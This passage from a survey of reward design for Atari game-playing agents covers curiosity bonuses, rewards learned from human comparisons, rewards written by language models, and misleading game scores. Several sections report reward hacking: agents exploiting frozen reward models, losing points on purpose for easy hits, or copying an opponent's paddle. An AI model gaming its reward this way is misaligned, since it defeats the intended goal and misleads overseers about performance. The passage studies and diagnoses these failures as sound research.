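None of these differences reaches two standard errors. In Venture, the standard error equals the average, as it would if one run scored about 1,250 and the other two scored zero. Burda and colleagues see no large difference and think the weight needs tuning.

This experiment also gives reason to doubt the large gains in Matusch and colleagues' recordings. Their score-only agent scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, while Burda and colleagues' score-only agent averaged 1,783 after the same number of frames. Matusch and colleagues' score-only and curiosity agents came from different code libraries, so part of the gap between them may come from the software.

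The RND paper combined the two rewards more carefully. Burda and colleagues counted future novelty rewards even past the end of a game, so that the agent would still attempt a difficult jump into a new room despite the risk of dying. Doing the same with points would create a loophole, because the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They therefore had the network estimate the two values separately, counting points only until the end of the current game, and added the estimates together. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the first level. Most of these experiments used almost two billion frames.

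Later tests were less favourable. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The recent bonuses brought no significant improvement in Montezuma's Revenge or the other games where points are hard to find. In easier games they could lower the score, sometimes below that of an agent that explores through occasional random moves. A bonus that never fades may also leave the agent with a worse final policy, according to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One remedy is to reduce the bonus during training, though this made Forbes and colleagues' agents worse.

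### Curiosity in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results on the hardest Atari games still use novelty, but no longer add it to the reward of the policy that plays the game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses it to decide where to search. The program runs many copies of a game and makes random moves in short bursts in each. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by the largest RND error. Without this novelty measure, the search for high-scoring play in Montezuma's Revenge failed. A second stage then trains a policy on the score alone, starting near the end of the best recorded games and gradually moving the starting point earlier.

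| Game | RND as a reward | MEME | Novelty-guided search, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 9,429 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 7,821 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 2,583 | 6,436 |

MEME, the successor to Agent57, is one of the strongest methods that use novelty as a reward. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the search, unlike the two older methods, can return to any saved position during training. But the search and the RND agent measure novelty in the same way, so the gap suggests that training a policy to seek novelty is an inefficient way to use it.

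Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, keep intrinsic rewards but use them to train a set of skills, such as moving left and grabbing any rope on the way. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features of the screen that change slowly during play. Each feature u gives two skills, one rewarded for raising it and the other for lowering it:

r = u(later screen) − u(earlier screen), or the negative of this

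Like potential-based shaping, this reward cancels out if the agent goes forward and back. A main network, trained only on the score, then chooses between the skills and single joystick moves. In Private Eye, the agent learned a skill for reaching a gun the player needs, which takes about 600 correct decisions. Over ten of the hardest games, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of human performance after 200 million frames. It outscored the other tested agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but no tested agent got a positive score in Pitfall. Training without the skills cut the median by more than half at 100 million frames.

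Researchers also use curiosity rewards outside Atari. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) states that curiosity can make the score unnecessary in Atari, which is true of Breakout but not of Seaquest or Ms. Pac-Man. It finds Game Boy games too complex to complete with curiosity alone, and uses the reward to search for interesting stretches of play. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to the task reward when training vision-language models as agents. A curiosity weight between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best, encouraging exploration without overshadowing the task.

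## Rewards learned from human judgements or written by language models

A reward learned from human judgements can reflect what people want the agent to do, which a curiosity reward does not. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of an agent's play, then used their judgements to train a network, the *reward model*, that supplied the agent's reward. Across seven Atari games, some of these agents played about as well as agents trained on the game score, and in Enduro training on human judgements worked better than training on the score. But when all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to keep the ball in play forever without scoring.

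### From comparisons to a reward

The method runs three processes at the same time. The agent plays the game and uses A2C to learn from the reward model's output. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person. The reward model trains on the person's answers, so the agent's reward keeps changing as the agent learns.

In the Atari experiments, each clip covered 25 decisions, or about 1.7 seconds. The person picked the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair. Let R(A) be the sum of the model's rewards over the steps of clip A. The model's prediction that the person will prefer A to B is

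P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into ratings. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the agent wins a point in clip A and only returns the ball in clip B, and the model currently gives the clips totals of 1.2 and 0.2. Since exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.2) is 1.22, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 3.32/4.54, or 73%. The training error is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. When the person picks A, training raises A's total and lowers B's. If the totals reached 2 and 0, the predicted chance would be 88% and the error 0.13. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the 73%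 to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two totals, so adding the same amount to the reward on every step doesn't change them. The comparisons therefore can't show whether an ordinary step's reward should be above or below zero. With an end-of-game signal, the sign would matter a great deal, as it does for the constant rewards that Burda and colleagues discuss. Christiano and colleagues withheld that signal because it gives away information about the task, and withholding it also made the undetermined sign harmless.

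To prevent the reward model from inferring the reward from the display, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle in all seven games. It also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

Human judgements are slow to collect, so the method has to work with few of them. The 5,500 comparisons for each game took about five hours and covered at most 275,000 of the agent's 50 million decisions, about half a percent. The first 500 pairs showed random play, and new comparisons became less frequent as training went on. To get more from each answer, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the judgements and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In their tests, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random in some tasks.

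### Seven games without the score

The judges were contractors who first played the game for five minutes. They received a short guide to good play (in Pong, knocking the ball past the opponent and not letting it past the player's own paddle) and instructions to judge only what happened in the clip. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on judgements from a program that always preferred the clip with more game reward. These judgements reflect the score accurately, so they show how much the method loses even without human error.

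The table compares agents trained on computer-made judgements with agents trained on the score. The figures in the last column come from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up study:

| Game | Result compared with the score reward | Score with 5,500 computer-made judgements |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Equal or close | 10,000 |
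| Pong | Equal or close | 20 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | 1,200 |
| Q\*bert | Close in the end, but slower | 13,000 |
| Breakout | Never equal | 20 |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, but often past the first level | not listed |
| Enduro | Both did badly | 0 |

Agents trained on human judgements usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of computer-made ones, or slightly worse, though Christiano and colleagues trained only one agent per game on human judgements. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human judgements never got past the first level. Clips of under two seconds may be too confusing to judge in that game.

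In Enduro, a race in which the player has to pass other cars, an agent trained on human judgements did better than agents trained on the score with the A3C family of algorithms. An agent that moves at random hardly ever passes a car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The judges tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent a reward much earlier. Their preference worked like the bonuses that Kaplan and colleagues wrote for Montezuma's Revenge, except that nobody had to define progress in code. However, DQN trained on the score did about as well as the agent trained on human judgements, so a different learning algorithm could also have solved the problem.

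### Keeping level with the other cars

Christiano and colleagues also trained an agent in Enduro to avoid both passing other cars and being passed, a goal that the game score doesn't express. They judged the clips by this goal themselves. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The evidence comes from videos because there was no score to measure the result.

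This goal resembles the close match in Pong that Muszyński and Wang tried to teach with a hand-written reward. A judge can see from a single clip of Enduro whether the cars are level, but can't tell who is ahead from a clip of Pong with the score blacked out. An agent would probably struggle to learn to win 11–10 by the same method.

### A Pong agent with outdated judgements

To test whether comparisons collected during training matter, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents only on comparisons collected at the beginning. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A program made the judgements in this test and favoured winning points, so the long rallies didn't result from a preference for them.

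Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, so a model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, early play consists mostly of misses. In tests by Muszyński and colleagues, a random player lost 15 points for every one it won. Early clips therefore show many lost points and very few won ones. A model could predict nearly all the judgements of these clips correctly by giving −1 for a lost ball and 0 for everything else.

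Tampuu and colleagues used that reward to get rallies of several hundred hits. An agent trained on it learns to return the ball, and once it stops missing, its reward can't go any higher. If the judge were still comparing new clips, some comparisons would pair a won point with an ordinary rally. The judge would choose the won point, the reward model would raise its reward for winning, and the agent would have a reason to attack. A frozen reward model can't be corrected this way because it no longer learns from new comparisons.

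### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with recordings of an expert playing. Their DQN-based agent first learned to imitate the recordings, then trained on rewards from a model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them computer-generated. In some runs, they also generated comparisons automatically by ranking clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play.

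The table shows the expert's average score and the average scores of two agents that both used the recordings. The agents with a learned reward also had the automatic comparisons:

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | Score reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
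| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the learned reward produced a higher game score than training on the score itself in Pong and Private Eye, and a lower one in the other seven games. Ibarz and colleagues note that the comparison favours the score reward, because the reward model learned from judgements on less than 1% of the agent's play.

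Recordings of expert play helped most in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because a judge can't reward good play that the agent never happens to produce. In Enduro, where the expert was weak, the agent did worse with the recordings than without them, when it scored 1,600.

The shortfall is largest in Seaquest, where the player has to surface for air and the agent never learned to. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a penalty smaller than the reward the agent gained by staying down and shooting for longer. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward, because a judge gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. The large bonus for bringing a full load of divers to the surface therefore had too little influence on the agent, much as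 it would under clipping.

### Frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model was still being updated, although a fixed reward might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed steeply during training while the real score collapsed. This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in training while doing badly on the intended goal.

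*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how one of these agents stayed at the top of a ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and another paced back and forth below a window in Private Eye.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to poorly timed rewards. Each judgement applies to a whole clip, so a model can fit the judgements by rewarding the steps that lead up to scoring a point as well as the scoring itself. This hardly matters over long stretches of normal play, because the approach and the point occur together. But an agent trained on the model can repeat the approach without ever scoring. Potential-based shaping would subtract the reward when the agent retreated, but nothing guarantees that a learned reward will do the same.

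Marklund and colleagues argue instead that the problem starts with the human judges, who may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, even if nothing good has happened yet. In the paper's example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through a useful state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a reward of M before returning to the start. If the wait averages 15 steps and M is 20, each round takes 17 steps and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step.

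If the judges value each state by the rewards it leads to, the useful state is worth 16.8 more than the ordinary state, and the goal 18.9 more. Marklund and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such judges' choices between single steps will learn these values as if they were rewards. An agent can then collect 16.8 on every step by staying in the useful state, but an average of only 2.1 per step by cycling through the goal. It therefore stays in the useful state, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

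The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge looks like such a useful state. But the frozen models apparently came from runs with computer-made judgements, which count only what happens within the clip and not what it might lead to, so the timing explanation fits those agents better. The argument about promising positions applies more naturally to human judges.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. While comparisons continued, the predicted reward sometimes rose as the score fell, but only temporarily. Once an agent used a loophole often, clips of it were judged and the model learned to stop rewarding it. The researchers conclude that continued feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games.

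In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded play and never produces new clips for people to judge. *OPRIDE* (2026) applies preference learning to this setting and tests it on five Atari games, using judgements from 15 people with gaming experience. It outperformed the other tested methods in all five games. It adjusts the discount on future rewards according to how uncertain its estimates are, to limit the effect of errors in the reward model.

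### What the human judges preferred

New comparisons can correct a reward model that predicts its judges' preferences wrongly, but they can't help if the judges reward the wrong thing. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on human judgements, collecting new comparisons throughout training. These agents mostly performed about as well as agents trained on computer-made judgements, but they did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

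In Pong and Breakout, the judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball go because the next serve offered an easy hit. A reward for hits can therefore lead an agent to lose points on purpose, as well as to prolong rallies.

The length of the clips may explain the judges' choices. Many 1.7-second clips of Pong contain no point, so a judge has to decide based on something else, such as a clean hit. Christiano and colleagues' guide for Breakout listed hitting the ball with the paddle among the things to look for, but their guide for Pong mentioned only the ball getting past a paddle.

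In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalised deaths, which do not reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. These mistakes also did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, but made little difference in most of the other games.

The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They may have meant to encourage exploration, but this trapped the agent in unproductive, repetitive behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". They had expected human judges to be most useful in games that require exploration, but found that recordings of an expert gave much more consistent guidance.

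### A reward model that relied on the score display

A reward model can also match the judgements for the wrong reason. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such cases by blurring one small region of the screen at a time and recording how much the model's output changed. They trained their models directly on the games' rewards, which is easier than learning from human judgements.

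In Breakout, the model relied mostly on the position of the ball, which is a sensible way to predict when a brick will break. The score display was no use there because it changes one step too late. In Seaquest, the display changes on the same step as the reward, and the model relied mostly on that. It only had to detect that some pixels had changed, without reading the digits.

Michaud and colleagues then removed the display without retraining the models. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. They also trained new agents for 10 million steps with and without the display:

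| Game | Display | Trained on the real reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 |

Removing the display lowered the score of the Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward by only 24%, even though its reward model had lost its main source of information. The score of the agent trained on the real reward fell by 47%, although its reward hadn't changed. Differences between individual training runs may therefore account for much of the variation in the table. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their method can show which parts of the screen affect a reward model, but not whether an agent trained on that model will play well.

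Michaud and colleagues give a clearer case of a hidden fault from a small grid world, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The reward model had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible, which worked perfectly in training because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. When they erased the goal from the picture, the model gave a reward of about 1 even though the agent had reached nothing. If the agent could destroy the goal, such a model would reward it for doing so.

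### Rewards written by language models

A designer can inspect a reward more easily if it is ordinary program code, and language models can write that code from a description of the game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a toolkit for altering Atari games, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a Seaquest reward that would encourage rescuing divers. They supplied a short description of the game and a list of its objects, leaving out the score. The resulting code checks these conditions on every step:

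| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The submarine touches a diver | +0.1 |
| The player's torpedo hits an enemy | +0.05 |
| The submarine touches an enemy | −0.1 |
| An enemy missile hits the submarine | −0.05 |
| Oxygen is at 20 or below | −0.05 |
| Oxygen is at 10 or below | a further −0.1 |

Delfosse and colleagues report that agents learned from this reward, and they call it useful. They don't say how many divers the agents rescued, so it is hard to tell whether the reward produced the more peaceful play they wanted. The code gives some reason for doubt, because it rewards picking up a diver but not bringing one to the surface, and shooting two enemies earns as much as one pickup. The penalty for one step with very little oxygen is 0.15, which is larger than the penalty for one step of contact with an enemy, although the contact destroys the submarine. The program also contains functions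 for losing lives and for awarding 1,000 points per diver, but the reward never uses them.

*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it compared agents on the native score. GPT-4 Turbo wrote rewards for four games, again without access to the score. In the full method, the language model first wrote functions describing how objects relate to one another, such as whether two had collided. It then wrote a reward using those functions and rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1. In a simpler version, it wrote the reward in one step. For Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the full method gave +1 for reaching the top, a small reward for progress and −1 for hitting a car.

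The agents trained for 10 million frames with PPO, three runs for each reward. Their average native scores were:

| Game | Score reward | Written reward, full method | Written reward, simpler version | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

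In Freeway and Pong, the agent trained with the full method scored within about a point of the agent trained on the game score. In Seaquest, it reached about 60% of the score-trained agent's total. In Skiing, every trained agent did worse than random play, including the one trained on the score.

The simpler version failed completely in Freeway because its code didn't identify which chicken the player controlled, so the agent had nothing useful to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues found the bug by reading the program, which they couldn't have done with a reward model made of network weights. They used one written reward per game and method, so a chance bug in one program could account for much of the difference between the two versions. They acknowledge that asking for intermediate functions can't rule out such bugs.

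### Revising a reward after watching the results

The language model used by Kaufmann and colleagues wrote each reward without information about how the agent behaved, so the size of each reward had to rest on a guess at how often the rewarded event would occur. Other methods revise the reward based on the agent's results. *RF-Agent* (2026), for example, uses a tree search to explore alternative reward programs for tasks such as controlling a simulated four-legged robot.

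Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, left the program alone and revised only its weights. They worked with a racing game, not an Atari game, and wanted a car to complete laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. The reward was a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

The four terms f measured speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track. OpenAI's o3 model proposed the weights w, an agent trained on the resulting reward, and a program summarised how the agent had driven. The language model then received the summary along with all its earlier weights and proposed new ones. A human expert worked from the same written summaries, without seeing the car either. The table gives the share of test runs in which the car completed its lap:

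| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model made most of its progress after a single summary, while the expert started more slowly and reached a higher peak. The expert mainly raised the penalty for leaving the road, from 1 at the start to 50 in the fourth round. Doubling it to 100 then cut the success rate from 93.6% to 26.0%, and in more than half of the runs the car ran out of time. The heavier penalty presumably led the car to drive slowly rather than finish the lap. Results in that last round had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across the five random seeds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

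The loop can correct only problems that show up in its summaries, and Afonso and colleagues let the user choose what those summaries measure. If a user wanted long rallies in Pong and reported only paddle hits per point, the language model could not detect that the agents had stopped serving. Adding the serving time, which Tampuu and colleagues recorded, would reveal the problem after the first round of training.

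## When the score itself rewards the wrong behaviour

Kaufmann and colleagues judged their written rewards by the native score, which makes sense only if a higher score means better play, and in Kangaroo it doesn't. According to the manual, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to the top floor, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She also gets points for punching monkeys. While testing their HackAtari toolkit, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys brings 4.5 times as many points as the goal in the manual, and agents trained on the score learn to fight.

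### Fighting monkeys or rescuing the joey

A better learning algorithm wouldn't solve this problem, because the agents already pursue the behaviour that earns the most points. An agent that went straight for the joey would score lower, even though reaching the joey is the goal given in the manual.

The joey is also hard to reach. Delfosse and colleagues used HackAtari, which changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory, to remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo. This made the climb safe and left nobody to punch, but PPO agents trained on this version for 10 million frames still averaged 0 points. When the agents also started on a random floor, often closer to the joey, they learned to reach it. Removing the more tempting reward was therefore not enough, presumably because an agent that starts at the bottom almost never reaches the joey by chance.

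An added reward for the climb can help with both problems. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds this one to the score:

r = (pixels moved along the floor in the right direction) + (pixels climbed)/5

The correct direction is left on the top floor, where the joey is, and alternates on each floor below. Moving back cancels the reward for moving forward, as in potential-based shaping, though this formula leaves out the discount factor. The code also sets the reward to zero on the step after a lost life, so the agent keeps its reward for a climb that ended in death.

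The agents in this experiment, called SCoBots, choose moves using a list of objects and the distances between them instead of the picture. A decision tree makes the choice, so a person can read the reason for each move. With the added reward, SCoBots completed the level in 100% of tests. Agents trained on the score alone collected points but did not complete the level.

### A reward that arrives too late

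In Skiing, the player has to get down a slope quickly and pass through gates, which are pairs of flags. The agent loses between 3 and 7 points for time on every step, but it receives the reward for all the gates it passed in one sum at the end of the run.

Suppose passing a gate earns the agent 500 points, but it receives them 500 steps later, at the end of the game. With γ = 0.99, those points add only 3.3 to the return when the agent passes the gate, less than a typical time penalty for a single step. The agent also can't tell which of its hundreds of moves earned the final sum. Agents trained on the score did worse than random play in both the SCoBots experiment and Kaufmann and colleagues' tests.

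The first attempt at a repair rewarded the agent for its horizontal position relative to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, where it could keep collecting the reward. A second term, for speed down the slope, got it moving again. HackAtari's description of the repair is a reward for passing between the poles, but the published formula doesn't count gates. It pays for progress towards the flags plus speed:

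r = (reduction in distance to the two flags since the last step) + (downhill speed)

Measuring the change in distance also removes the reward for standing still.

The table gives the average native scores after 20 million frames, over three training runs. "Guided" SCoBots had the added rewards:

| Game | Deep network, score only | SCoBots, score only | SCoBots, guided | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
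| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

In Skiing, the guided agents closed 83% of the gap between random play and the human score. The game's own score therefore measured skiing ability reasonably well, even though it was a bad reward for learning to ski.

The added rewards may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers also hid from the guided agents any objects, distances and actions they considered irrelevant. In Seaquest, where the paper describes no added reward, guidance raised the average score from 1,055 to 2,411.

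The guided agents that rescued the joey in Kangaroo scored higher, but this doesn't mean that rescuing earns more points than fighting. A deep network in the same paper scored 13,297 points, over three times as many as the guided agents, using clipped rewards on an older version of the software. Ranking by points would put that network first without showing whether it ever reached the joey.

### Loops around a small reward

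Agents can also settle for behaviour that scores poorly. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained Rainbow and an improved version, Rainbow-IQN, on 61 games, and describe several cases in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* In Bank Heist, where the player drives through a series of cities and robs banks, the agent learned that bonuses reappear after a change of level. It collected the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, and its score stayed low. They found very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

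Discounting can make such a loop the best choice available. Suppose it gives a clipped reward of 1 every 50 decisions. A better part of the game gives 1 every 25 decisions, but the agent needs 200 decisions to get there. After 400 decisions, or less than half a minute, both routes have earned 8, and from then on the second is ahead. At γ = 0.99, however, their returns are

stay in the loop = 0.99⁵⁰/(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) = 1.53

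leave = 0.99²⁰⁰ × 0.99²⁵/(1 − 0.99²⁵) = 0.47

An agent that maximises the discounted return stays in the loop. Raising γ to 0.999 makes leaving the better choice, with a return of 32.3 compared with 19.5 for staying, but the agent would still have to discover the better part of the game. Toromanoff and colleagues think poor exploration is a common reason why agents get stuck. In Kangaroo, their agent found easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. They suspect that reward clipping made this worse.

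In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares because of reward clipping. Ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking the pins down one at a time brings many separate rewards of 1. The SCoBots paper offers some support for this explanation. Its deep network averaged 102 in Bowling with unclipped rewards and 51 with clipped ones, although the two tests also used different versions of the software. In Kangaroo, the network averaged 790 with unclipped rewards and 13,297 with clipped ones, so clipping can't be the main obstacle to scoring there.

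In River Raid, the player flies a jet that needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while flying over it earns no immediate points but refuels the jet, so the player can keep flying and scoring. Toromanoff and colleagues report that general-purpose agents don't learn that the container is useful and soon die, a problem that neither clipping nor a loop explains.

In Bank Heist, Bowling and River Raid, a player who scored more points would also be playing better, so a longer horizon, unclipped rewards or better exploration could help without changing the goal. In Kangaroo, an agent that got better at scoring points could simply be better at fighting monkeys, so the rescue calls for a different remedy.

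### The right reward and the wrong cue

A Pong agent can win nearly every match with a suitable reward and still not learn what its designer intended. Score-trained agents often place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights over 100,000 frames of play against a random agent. The ball also flickers, which may make the paddle easier to follow.

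The researchers noticed this by reading a SCoBot's decision tree, which based a move on the vertical gap between the two paddles. Ordinary networks were harder to diagnose because maps of the parts of the picture that influenced their moves highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from an agent that understood the game. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

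Delfosse and colleagues then changed how the opponent moves. In their "Lazy Enemy" version, it stands still after returning the ball and moves again only after the agent has hit it. This separates the two cues just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. The table gives the average results for PPO agents and a small group of people:

| Player | Trained on | Ordinary Pong | Lazy Enemy |
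|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO | Lazy Enemy | not listed | 18.1 |
| People | Ordinary Pong | −13.7 | −12.2 |

An opponent that stops moving should be easier to beat, so added difficulty can't explain the fall from 16.0 to −12.6. The agents trained on Lazy Enemy received the same ordinary score reward, but they succeeded because they practised in a game where following the opponent loses points. In this case, changing the training game fixed the problem without a change to the reward.

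A new reward would help only if it distinguishes following the ball from copying the opponent's paddle. Suppose the opponent's paddle lags 4 pixels behind the ball. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that copies the opponent can still hit the ball and its score doesn't suffer. A reward of +1 for each hit wouldn't help either, since the copying agent earns it just as often. If the penalty is instead the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, the copying agent receives a penalty of 4 on every step, while an agent that follows the ball receives none.

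The SCoBots paper tested such a distance penalty. The penalty also made early learning easier, because a beginner played a winning shot about every 820 steps, nearly three times as often as without it. The paper reports that agents trained with the penalty mastered Pong without relying on the opponent, but gives no separate scores for them with the opponent hidden.

The penalty may do little if the opponent's lag is very small, because copying it then incurs almost no penalty and a flickering ball may still be harder for the network to use. The penalty can also discourage good shots. To send the ball back at a steep angle, the agent has to hit it with the outer 3 pixels of the paddle, but a penalty measured from the paddle's centre is lowest for a flat return. Kaplan and colleagues' Breakout bonus had a similar drawback.

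Hiding the opponent from the agent is more direct. Guided SCoBots that could not see the opponent averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. They scored with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching wherever it is.

### More variations, and 128 people

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. The researchers tested ten kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training, and recruited people online to play one variation of each of 15 games. After exclusions, 128 people remained. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15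 minutes and a variation for another 15.

The table shows selected results for the Lazy Enemy version of Pong and for Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. The agents' figures average the middle half of their results:

| Player | Pong | Lazy Enemy | Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 9,669 | 19 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 6,244 | 0 |
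| PPO, objects in separate image layers | 19 | 17 | 1,800 | 0 |
| PPO, objects as a list of numbers | 19 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoBots | 16 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | 460 | 2,431 |

The Pong results confirm that the reward doesn't determine which cue an agent learns. All the PPO agents trained on the score, yet when the opponent stopped moving, one barely lost anything and another lost almost every point. The difference came from how the game was presented to them. Presenting it as objects doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the agent given a list of objects did worst. IMPALA, which learns from pictures with a larger network, lost only 3 points, though it had been much weaker in ordinary Pong.

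In Kangaroo, the agents had learned to earn points from monkeys, and the variation removed the monkeys, which is enough to explain their collapse without assuming they relied on a wrong cue. Their scores of zero still show that an agent can score 13,525, more than four times an expert human's score, and not reach the joey even when the way is safe. SCoBots also scored 0 in the original game, compared with the guided agents' 4,050 in 2024, so the two papers may have tested different versions of SCoBots.

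People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The comparison with the agents favours people. They read a description of the game's objective and scoring before they played, which the agents never received. They always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice, and unlike the agents, they could keep learning during the test. In Pong, people were losing heavily from the start, and even after improving modestly they scored only about 3 points more than the failing DQN and PPO agents.

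Some agents scored higher on a variation than on the original game. In Asterix, replacing the main character with Obelix raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much in that version, so the variation evidently changes how easily a player earns points. Delfosse and colleagues subtract the random score from each result, but this can't fully correct for a change in the value of points. The Pong result is harder to dismiss, because random play scores −20.6 in both versions.

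### The case for the score

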